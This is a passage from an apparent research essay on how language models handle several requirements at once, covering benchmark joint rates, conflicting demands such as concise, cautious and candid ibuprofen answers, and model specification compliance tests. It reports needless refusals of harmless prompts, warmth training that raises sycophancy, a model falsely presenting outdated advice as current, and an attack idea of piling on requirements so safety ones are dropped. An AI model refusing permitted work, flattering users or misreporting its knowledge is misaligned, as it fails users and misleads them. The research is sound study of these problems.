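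Pooling the models explains part of the difference. Suppose one model meets 90% of its requirements and another meets 10%, with independent failures. Squaring their 50% average gives a joint rate of 25% for two requirements, but their actual joint rates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the models first underestimates the joint rate because strong models produce most of the joint successes. An appendix lists each model's per-requirement rate at eight requirements. Raising each of these rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

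Pooling requirements of unequal difficulty doesn't have the same effect, provided that the test draws them at random. Suppose a model succeeds at half of the kinds of requirement 90% of the time and at the other half 10% of the time. A quarter of the pairs are easy and succeed 81% of the time, a quarter are hard and succeed 1% of the time, and the mixed half succeed 9% of the time. The average is 25%, exactly as if every requirement had a rate of 50%. (The benchmark's draws aren't quite random, because its compatibility check removes some sets, so difficulty may still play a small part.)

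Most of the remaining gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, therefore probably comes from failures clustering in the same responses. Vasileva measured clustering with the φ coefficient, which is 0 if failing one requirement is unrelated to failing another and 1 if the two always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was only 0.067. The highest values were around 0.5, mostly for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences can fail both a sentence-count requirement and an acrostic requirement.

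A weak correlation between pairs of requirements can greatly change the joint rate for a set of eight. In a simple model where some requests make every requirement harder to meet, a per-requirement rate of 41% and a correlation of 0.067 give a joint rate of about 0.5%, six times what it would be if the requirements were independent. The average φ also understates the clustering in some language models, because it uses the median model for each pair.

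The benchmark's own comparison with independence is hard to interpret because models beat the independent forecast by 26 points even with only one requirement, which has nothing to interact with. The forecast apparently used each requirement's average rate over all loads, which is lower than its rate when it is the only requirement. Vasileva acknowledges that this surplus is an artefact of the base rates.

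Some of the clustering comes from the scoring. Models had to put the final answer between special tags, and the program graded only the text inside them. When a model left the tags out, the program graded the whole reply, including any visible reasoning, which could break many requirements at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its replies, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When Gemini produced a clean answer, it tended to meet every requirement. With eight requirements, it met 30.2% of them on average. If all those successes came from answers that met all eight, Gemini alone would add two percentage points to the fifteen models' average joint rate.

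These three models' scores therefore partly measure their use of tags. DeepSeek's overall per-requirement and joint rates are both 22.4%, which also makes its clustering look more complete than it was. The per-requirement rate counts a request with twelve requirements twelve times, while the joint rate counts it once.

A typical pair of requirements is thus nearly independent in a typical model, but this doesn't justify multiplying averages across models. The benchmark measured the joint rate directly, so the sharp drop in that rate doesn't depend on this argument.

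### Conversations, tone and persona

In ordinary use, people often add requirements one at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, built conversations in which users do this and the last reply has to meet all the requirements. They tested 14 models on two kinds of requirement. A program checks format requirements, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one, while semantic requirements, such as keeping a tone or a persona, mostly need a language model to judge them.

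To ensure every task was solvable, the researchers kept only those a strong model had solved within eight attempts. The tasks were still difficult. The table shows the results for format requirements.

| Format requirements | Per-requirement rate, average | Joint rate, average | Joint rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 31.6% |

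Here only the joint rate fell, whereas in Vasileva's benchmark the rate for individual requirements fell too. Task selection may explain some of this difference. A task with three very hard requirements is less likely to remain in the set after the eight attempts than a task with one, so the longer lists may contain easier requirements.

Xu and colleagues also found that failures cluster in the same tasks. Every model's rate of meeting all requirements together was higher than the product of its rates for each requirement, by an average of 3.0 points with two requirements and 6.0 points with three. They attribute this to some tasks making every requirement hard to meet.

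Conversation length, which ranged from four to ten user turns, made no detectable difference. Models met early requirements as often as late ones, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. Length may matter in longer conversations. Kutomanov cites SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, in which success fell by more than 11% for a single constraint and more than 38% for several at once.

Reasoning before the answer helped considerably, unlike the planning prompt in the other benchmark. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's joint rate on format requirements from 22.3% to 37.6%. Reasoning may have helped more because it lets a model draft and check its answer as well as plan it.

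Semantic requirements were much easier, with an average per-requirement rate of 90.6%. The joint rate still fell as the lists grew longer.

| Semantic-split requirements in the task | Joint rate, average | Joint rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 75.7% | 84.2% |
| 4–6 | 71.7% | 82.3% |
| 7–9 | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| 10–14 | 42.1% | 55.5% |
| 15–20 | 28.3% | 51.4% |

These results are more encouraging for critiques than those for word counts and acrostics. The best model's rate of meeting every requirement in a task was only six percentage points lower on lists of seven to nine requirements than on the shortest lists. But even on the shortest lists, it missed at least one requirement in about one in six tasks. About a fifth of the requirements were simple enough for a program to check, and the group with the longest lists has only 24 tasks.

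### New kinds of requirement

Models that score well on familiar requirements don't always score well on unfamiliar ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 kinds of requirement missing from the older benchmark IFEval. One requires two statements for every question in the response. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, since they deliberately chose challenging requirements for IFBench.

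Scores have risen since. Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, lists 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 came second in Vasileva's benchmark. A model's ability to follow requirements evidently depends on which ones a test includes. All of these models now have newer versions, which may well score higher. But IFBench has been public since 2025, so developers can train on similar requirements, and a high score no longer shows that a model can follow requirements that are new to it.

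IFBench tests new kinds of requirement more than new combinations, and its prompts have at most two requirements each. The training experiments are better evidence about combinations. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more kinds of requirement for training and combined them with IFEval's. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, using programs to reward each requirement a response met. An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. It also improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose kinds of requirement were not in the training.

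Training with several requirements per prompt worked better than training with one. Training on prompts with up to five or six requirements gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even on IFEval and IFBench, whose prompts have at most three and two requirements respectively. This resembles the skill experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which practice combining some skills helped a model combine others. Training on a wider range of values for a requirement also helped. A model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits below 20 than a model trained on both ranges.

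The training also lowered the quality of answers. Asked to work out the best price for a flower shop while using certain keywords and highlighting some sections, one model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. The trained Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for general quality brought that score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30%. A model can thus comply with more of the listed requirements while doing worse at the request itself. Unless the list includes requirements such as "correct" and "helpful", a test that counts only the listed requirements will not detect this decline.

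### The same requirements in other words

A model may meet a set of requirements in one wording and miss them in another. When Dong and colleagues required models to pass ten variants of each IFEval prompt, the small Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8% of its score, more than three times GPT-5's relative loss. Models didn't always keep their original rank on the variants. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rose from seventeenth place to seventh.

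GPT-5's failures also appear to be concentrated in certain prompts. It passed all ten variants about 78% of the time, but would have done so only about 66% of the time if it had passed each one independently at its original rate of 95.9%. Rephrasing a failed request may therefore not help much.

One type of variant comes close to testing load. The researchers added a compatible extra requirement to each prompt, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, but graded only the original requirements. Any additional failures therefore come from the distraction. The same design would suit critiques. A developer could add "polite" to "concise and cautious" and check whether the answers remain concise and cautious.

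Of the remedies Dong and colleagues tried, generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones worked best. With this method, the small Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in the comparison. Like retries, the method depends on a way to recognise a good answer.

### What carries over to behaviour

The arithmetic applies to any requirements that a response either meets or misses, including "concise", "cautious" and "candid". The success rates generalize less readily to requirements like these. A model can miscount its sentences even when it understands the request, but if it doesn't mention the risk to the kidneys in an answer about ibuprofen, it may have misjudged what the user needs to know.

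If tracking is the hard part, some requirements should be easier to meet than others. Under the definitions used for the ibuprofen question, "cautious" takes one sentence that refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor, so models should still meet it fairly reliably when there are many requirements. "Concise" depends on every sentence, but a limit of 50 words is easier to meet than a target of exactly 50. "Candid" takes a sentence or two about the danger and how common it is, but another sentence can undo it by sounding too reassuring. No published benchmark has tested these predictions.

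Results for less mechanical requirements also vary with the task. In the programming benchmark, models met over 70% of some concrete constraints, such as which library to use, but under 40% of constraints on code quality. In Xu and colleagues' conversations, models did far better on tone and persona than on format. So "semantic" requirements are too mixed a group to have a typical success rate.

One of the conversations shows how a lapse in honesty can be easy to miss when a response meets its other requirements. The operator told the model to act as a playful social media adviser whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to acknowledge this limit when asked about later trends. A user then asked what was popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, suggested hashtags, included an emoji and avoided insulting competitors. It met five of the six requirements, but failed the one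 about honesty by presenting its advice as the latest for June 2024.

If models drop some requirements before others, the order matters for safety. Vasileva warns that an attacker could add many requirements to a prompt so that the model neglects the ones about safety. The benchmark contained no safety requirements, so it did not test how well this would work.

Behavioural requirements are also harder to grade. Programs misgrade even simple requirements. An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark found grading errors in about 10% of the recorded failures. Some responses were marked as failures only because a closing note mentioned the letter "j", which they had otherwise avoided. Programs can also pass responses that should fail. In the current version, 82% of the passes on a requirement to include code blocks came from empty blocks.

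Language models used as judges add errors of their own. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 5–7% of the requirements, which is uncomfortably close to the overall failure rate of about 9%. Judges can also be far too lenient. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which responses had to meet ten checkable instructions. A judge model passed 65.7% of the responses, while a program checking the same instructions passed 21.3%.

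Judging errors accumulate across requirements, as the model's own errors do. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of met requirements, independently each time, a perfect model would be judged to meet all six of six requirements in only 83% of responses.

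## Requirements that pull against each other

Some answers fail because the demands on them conflict. The fifth premise in the case for yes is that one response can meet all the requirements together, and this depends on the request as well as the requirements. If Rᵢ(x) is the set of responses to request x that meet requirement i, the premise holds for that request when the sets share at least one response:

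R₁(x) ∩ R₂(x) ∩ … ∩ Rₖ(x) ≠ ∅

Conjunctions fall into three kinds:

- In a compatible conjunction, meeting one requirement makes the others no harder. A short essay can easily include the word "solar" and contain no digits.
- In a competing conjunction, the requirements get in each other's way, but a skilled writer can still meet them all. The first ibuprofen answer did so by fitting a referral, a danger and its likelihood into 45 words.
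- In an impossible conjunction, no response will do, as when a text must avoid the letter "e" and include "telephone".

Even a perfect model fails requests whose requirements contradict each other, so if these make up 5% of a test, the share of requests on which a model meets every requirement can't exceed 95%. Vasileva had a program to screen out such requests, but no program can detect when requirements like "cautious" and "candid" conflict.

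### Three more questions about ibuprofen

The combination "concise, cautious and candid" can be any of the three kinds. Suppose a healthy user asks whether Nurofen is the same as ibuprofen. A model can answer in one short sentence and still have room to mention side effects and suggest asking a pharmacist. The requirements are compatible here, although the user hardly needs the referral.

A second user takes a water tablet, an ACE inhibitor and a blood thinner, has had a stomach ulcer, and asks which of these matter. They all do, so the necessary warning is long. It can still fit:

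"All four matter, so it's best to speak to a doctor before taking any ibuprofen. It can damage the kidneys when taken with a water tablet and an ACE inhibitor, and it can cause serious bleeding if you take a blood thinner or have had an ulcer. Most people have neither problem, but your risk is higher than most people's."

That is 47 words, which leaves almost no room under the 50-word limit. If the user also asks for the warning signs of each harm and a safer painkiller, 50 words will probably be too few to satisfy every requirement.

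A third user has taken ibuprofen with a water tablet and an ACE inhibitor for two weeks and has passed hardly any urine since yesterday. The candid answer, that the kidneys may be injured and the user needs urgent medical help, is alarming and short. Whether it is also cautious depends on what "cautious" means.

### When one requirement changes another

A critic who calls a medical answer cautious may mean that it protects the user or that it is noncommittal. For most questions about ibuprofen, advice to ask a pharmacist does both. For the third user, the two meanings lead to opposite answers. A protective answer tells the user to get help today, while a noncommittal one might mention that many things affect urine output.

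If the critique also includes "candid", only the protective meaning makes sense. One requirement can therefore change the meaning of another, much as "small" means a different size in "small elephant" than in "small mouse".

This makes recombination harder for an FCP. If the training critiques used "cautious" only for vague answers, the model has learned that the word means noncommittal. Applying that same meaning to "cautious and candid" would produce a bad answer. The model needs a meaning that its critiques never illustrated, and may have to get it from pretraining. Separate pass-or-fail tests for each word can miss this problem because they fix each word's meaning before the words are combined.

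### Warmth and accuracy

Even when two requirements are compatible in principle, strengthening one in a trained model can weaken the other. The best evidence concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses and compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

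The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Three models fine-tuned on cold rewrites of the same responses did about as well as the original models or better, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a rise of 7.0 points. They also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have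 missed most of the damage.

A doctor can be both kind and right, so warmth and accuracy may compete but are not incompatible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth alone and never asked for both traits, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would fail at the combination. Prompting for warmth instead of training for it had smaller and less consistent effects. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, but leave open whether that would preserve both traits.

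An FCP could pick up the same link from its critiques, if the warm answers in its training data tended to agree with users.

### Brevity and error

Brevity can reduce accuracy, though it sometimes improves it. In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues gave 17 models questions based partly on satire and misleading forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer has to reject the premise, which takes more words than naming a country. Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

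Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a large effect in the other direction. From 1,485 benchmark problems, Hakim selected 115 on which small models had beaten large ones, then limited answers to under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models lost about three points. Hakim attributes the gain to cutting needless elaboration. Some of it may be regression to the mean, since the problems were chosen because large models had done badly on them. Brevity also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models in reading comprehension, where a model often has to connect several sentences of a passage.

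Longer answers can also contain a larger share of errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. This measure, factual precision, counts only the facts an answer states, so the evasive ibuprofen answer would score perfectly even though it leaves out the danger.

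The requirements "concise" and "correct" tend to compete when a correct answer has to explain or contradict something, and to support each other when extra words only add opportunities for mistakes. The seemingly reassuring results on brevity in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a model can be brief and still candid about a drug.

### Caution and needless refusal

Developers often worry that a model cautious enough to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse harmless ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models with public parameters answered dangerous requests and how often they refused harmless ones. The two rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.032. The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, together with some toxic ones.

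| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that drew unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen2.5 did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so safety doesn't always require needless refusals. But a comparison between models can't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. That might still increase the model's needless refusals, and differences between developers' methods could hide this effect in the correlation across models.

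The same objection applies less to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), in which OpenAI rewarded a model for being as helpful as possible within safety limits, instead of teaching it a strict choice between answering and refusing. In controlled experiments, and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, the new training improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and made answers more helpful. This is good evidence that a model can learn to meet the competing requirements of safety and helpfulness together.

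A yes-or-no count of refusals can miss answers that hedge but still help. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 19 models 141 biology prompts that kept the task the same and varied only the risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated the levels of risk best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. At the highest level of risk, nine of 18 models often hedged and still helped. Such an answer may be the right way to meet the demands to help and to avoid harm, or it may provide dangerous information despite its disclaimer.

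### Can a specification settle the conflicts in advance?

A developer might object that a well-written specification removes these problems. Its writers could rank the requirements, so that caution always comes before brevity, or define the terms precisely enough that the requirements never conflict.

Precise definitions do help models label conversations consistently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, asked models to label conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. One set of definitions had a paragraph for each category, and the other had a long document for each, with exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document was over 300 lines long. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000 when using the short definitions, but the strongest models disagreed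 on fewer than 3 per 1,000 when using the long ones. In one comparison, the long definitions reduced disagreement by a factor of 57.

People benefited less than models did. Three human annotators with the long document for non-violent crime failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 test prompts, compared with 84 for three models. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep so many rules in mind and rely on intuition instead.

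Even so, definitions don't cover every case. For the ibuprofen question, "cautious" means telling the user to consult someone before the first dose. The user with possible kidney injury took the first dose two weeks ago, so no answer can meet that definition, however well it protects the user. A writer can add a clause for people who have already taken the drug, but the next unforeseen case will need another. Berlin and Swanda work in a similar way, using disagreements between models to find gaps and adding a ruling for each. Their task was simpler than writing an answer, since each label concerned one category at a time.

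Ranking has a different weakness. If caution strictly outranks brevity, any small gain in caution justifies any number of extra words, and the model should warn about every rare side effect. The writer probably wants the model to exceed the word limit for important warnings but not for trivial ones. That requires judging how much each warning matters, and ranking caution above brevity doesn't provide that judgement.

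Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this judgement to a judge's discretion in court. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that principles have weight, whereas rules either apply or don't. When people choose the better of two responses, the principles can all favour the same one (consensus), different ones (conflict) or neither (indifference). In one example, a tired user who can't concentrate asks for help, and the principles are to be accurate, refer to experts and reduce anxiety. Depending on how these principles are ranked, the preferred answer might promise that the user is healthy or raise the possibility of a brain tumour.

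Applying several principles also requires a rule for combining their verdicts. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes applying the same principles under different rules and measuring how often the results differ. One rule is a majority vote among the principles, and another is to follow the applicable principle that has best matched past judgements. Suppose the principles are "concise", "polite" and "candid". A short, polite, evasive answer beats a long, blunt, candid one by two votes to one under the first rule, but loses under the second if "candid" has the best record. The difference comes from the choice of rule, which the written principles don't specify.

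Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes that adding to the list can't close this gap, because someone must still decide what each principle requires in a particular case. Definitions are still useful, since the labelling experiment shows that they can settle most ordinary disputes. But the remaining disputes are likely to involve unusual combinations, where a model also has the least training to draw on.

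### Stress-testing a published specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest search for such disputes. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote user requests that forced a choice between the values in a pair. To make the choice harder, the researchers added versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected about 300,000 varied ones.

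Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and then placed the twelve answers on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions, taken for whichever of the two values divides them more:

D(x) = max over v of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ)

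Here rᵢᵛ is model i's position on value v. In over 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers looked for gaps in a real text by checking five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, an answer counts as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

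| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative. When five models give very different answers, at least one should normally be acceptable if the text is clear and consistent, so if all five fail, the text itself may be at fault. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% in those with the least. Difficult requests could produce some of this pattern even if the text is sound, because they make models both disagree and make mistakes.

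Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that some principles conflicted outright. When a user requested risky information with a possible research use, the instruction to assume good intentions went against the safety rules. Other principles were open to interpretation, such as keeping an "objective point of view" on whether to charge poorer regions less. Others were too coarse to distinguish between answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused and only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the judges passed all the answers.

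The judges often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict on 68–77% of the answers, and overall agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another failed it because of the omissions.

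Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty text, and can mislead in both directions. Models may disagree because their training differs, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. So the researchers examined the text directly. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition P for when it applies and a behaviour Q that it requires. Two rules are inconsistent if some situation s meets this test:

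Pᵢ(s) and Pⱼ(s) both hold, and no response satisfies both Qᵢ(s) and Qⱼ(s)

The test must also account for exceptions and examples in the text. The Model Spec already ranks its rules by levels of authority, so the researchers compared only rules at the same level. For every clash it reported, Claude Opus 5 had to describe a concrete situation and argue that nothing else in the text resolved it. It found 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers stopped requiring this argument, the model reported 221 candidates, but only three held up. Most apparent contradictions therefore disappear on a careful reading.

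In one confirmed clash, a developer's software needs a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Pointing out the mistake breaks a rule against adding comments, and leaving it unmentioned breaks a rule about flagging false premises. Another confirmed case is less convincing. A parent describes putting a child at risk, then writes "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. These rules seem to compete, but the first only gives permission, so a model that declines to flatter breaks neither, and its reply could be both tactful and honest.

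Finding five clashes among 405 rules is reassuring for ordinary pairs, but the search didn't cover larger sets. A 50-word response might manage to be any two of "concise", "cautious" and "candid" but not all three. A text can therefore pass every pairwise check and still contain requirements that can't all be met.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a model fails at a new conjunction, it may have failed to recombine what it learned, the demands may clash, or the judges may disagree about what the words mean. Only a failure to recombine counts against the premise that requirements keep their effect in new combinations. A developer can separate the causes with three checks, in this order:

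1. Several judges grade the answer independently on each requirement. If they split, the developer clarifies the definition and has them grade it again. Model judges should come from different companies, because Berlin and Swanda warn that models from the same family share biases and may agree on a reading that the text doesn't settle.
2. If the judges agree that the answer fails, skilled writers try to produce one for the same request that every judge passes. A single success proves that the requirements can be met together. Repeated failure suggests a clash but doesn't prove one, except in cases like "telephone" where a proof exists.
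3. If a passing answer exists, the developer gives the same request to a second copy of the model, trained with the combination included. If that copy succeeds, novelty is the likely cause. If it also fails, the model may have linked two traits, as with warmth and accuracy.

Suppose a model fails 100 requests for "concise, cautious and candid" answers. The judges remain split on 20 of them, and the writers find no passing answer for 15 of the other 80. The second copy also fails 40 of the remaining 65. That leaves 25 that look like failures to recombine. Some of those may be due to chance, because two training runs rarely fail on exactly the same requests. Training another copy without the combination would show how many of the 25 disappear by chance.

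## The reliability a safety specification needs

Whether 25 failures to recombine are too many depends on the number of requests and the consequences of each failure. In 500 requests, 25 failures is a failure rate of 5%, which users might tolerate if the answers are merely too long. Much lower rates can be unacceptable when an answer can hurt someone. A service that answers a million questions about medicines each day would give 1,000 bad answers if it failed on 0.1% of them.

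A safety specification is a written statement of how a model must and must not behave, and some developers publish theirs. A response must follow all of the specification's rules, so one that follows nine and breaks the tenth has failed.

### Rules and judgement in two specifications

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value requires of a model. Minimizing harm, for example, means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. Acting with care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

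The rules under these values differ in strength. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec. Users can override user-level principles by saying so, while guidelines are weak defaults that even an implied preference can override. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that can be changed, with firm limits only where people need protection.

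Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* relies more on judgement, and most of its January 2026 text describes factors for the model to weigh. Anthropic keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours because fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, as it explains in *Claude's new constitution*, the post introducing the document. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two companies has widened, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic describing a character. But in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it also wants its models to use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

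A model either keeps a rule or breaks it, so a tester can measure a joint rate. But if a model has to weigh brevity against completeness, a 60-word answer about ibuprofen may be right, and a tester can grade only the overall decision. Anthropic accepts that good judgement adapts to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Judgement is therefore most useful for novel combinations, where no rule fits, but its reliability is also hardest to establish there.

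### How many demands apply to one response

Suppose the ibuprofen user asks the question in ChatGPT, which remembers from an earlier conversation that the user once had a stomach ulcer. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the Spec's new section on context. Together with the five values and the rule against flattery, it places at least eight demands on the answer:

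- Use the ulcer only if that helps more than it risks, since the information may be out of date.
- Keep what the user said apart from what the model inferred.
- Ask, or state the assumption, if something is unclear or sensitive.
- Be truthful about what the model doesn't know.
- Account for the foreseeable consequences of the advice.
- Help the user to understand and decide.
- Follow professional norms.
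- Don't just tell the user what they want to hear.

"Concise, cautious and candid" brings the total to eleven demands, though some overlap. If the joint failure rate has to stay below 0.1% and each failure occurs in a different response, the model can violate each demand in only about 0.009% of responses on average, or one in 11,000.

The demands also change with the request. If the user next asks for a message telling colleagues why the user is skipping a charity run, the message probably must not mention the ulcer. In the Spec's own example, a woman tells the model about her pregnancy and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

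Real requests often involve several rules at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, labelled 1,000 cases from chatbots in use at organizations. More than one of the organization's policies applied in 47.6% of them, and those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong.

### What compliance tests have measured

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026, before the reorganization. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each written to test one of 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three to choose from. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

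GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight situations by how important or common they are. The prompts were also simple and made no attempt to trick the model. The grader was given the whole Spec, but each rubric focused on one clause, so the scores are closer to how often a model meets a single requirement than to how often it meets all of them at once.

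Outside researchers had tried something similar six months earlier. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether each company's model follows that company's own document, as judged by a model from the same company. They wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements and scored one statement at a time. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's document was an old set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot. All the models are now several generations old.

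Two tests from 2026 count the demands together. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a code of conduct for social behaviour, with rules against flattery, claiming human experiences and failing to tell a confused user that the model is an AI. They collected 969 opening messages, some from real ChatGPT users and some rewritten from real messages, with about three checks per message. Liu, Hu and colleagues invented 30 companies with a total of 882 policy rules and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. In one example, a user with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice. A good answer describes the food without giving medical advice.

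| Test | Models | Single demands failed | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUDAIMONIA, opening messages | Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| EUDAIMONIA, opening messages | GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% |
| EUDAIMONIA, longer conversations | Grok-4.7 | 20.1% | 39% |
| Company policies | Range over five models | 2.4–4.2% | 15.9–49.3% |

The last row is the most worrying. The first three rows measure both rates on the same responses, but Liu, Hu and colleagues also tested each policy in a separate request. Nearly all their combined requests involved two or three policies. Three policies with error rates of 4.2% could produce a joint failure rate of at most about 12.5%, even if every failure fell in a different response. Every model did worse than that, so the policies must have been harder to follow together than apart. In 13.6–43.3% of the combined requests, the model failed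 even though it had handled each policy correctly alone.

The test's design may explain some of this. The researchers designed the combined requests to test the boundary between two policies, so the requests are harder than an average customer's question. The EUDAIMONIA figures also overstate everyday failure rates, because its researchers selected checks that older models had failed. Nobody knows which of these combinations the models had seen in training, and none of the tests involved a feedback-conditional policy. The results are evidence about joint compliance in general, and the rates they show are far below 99.9%.

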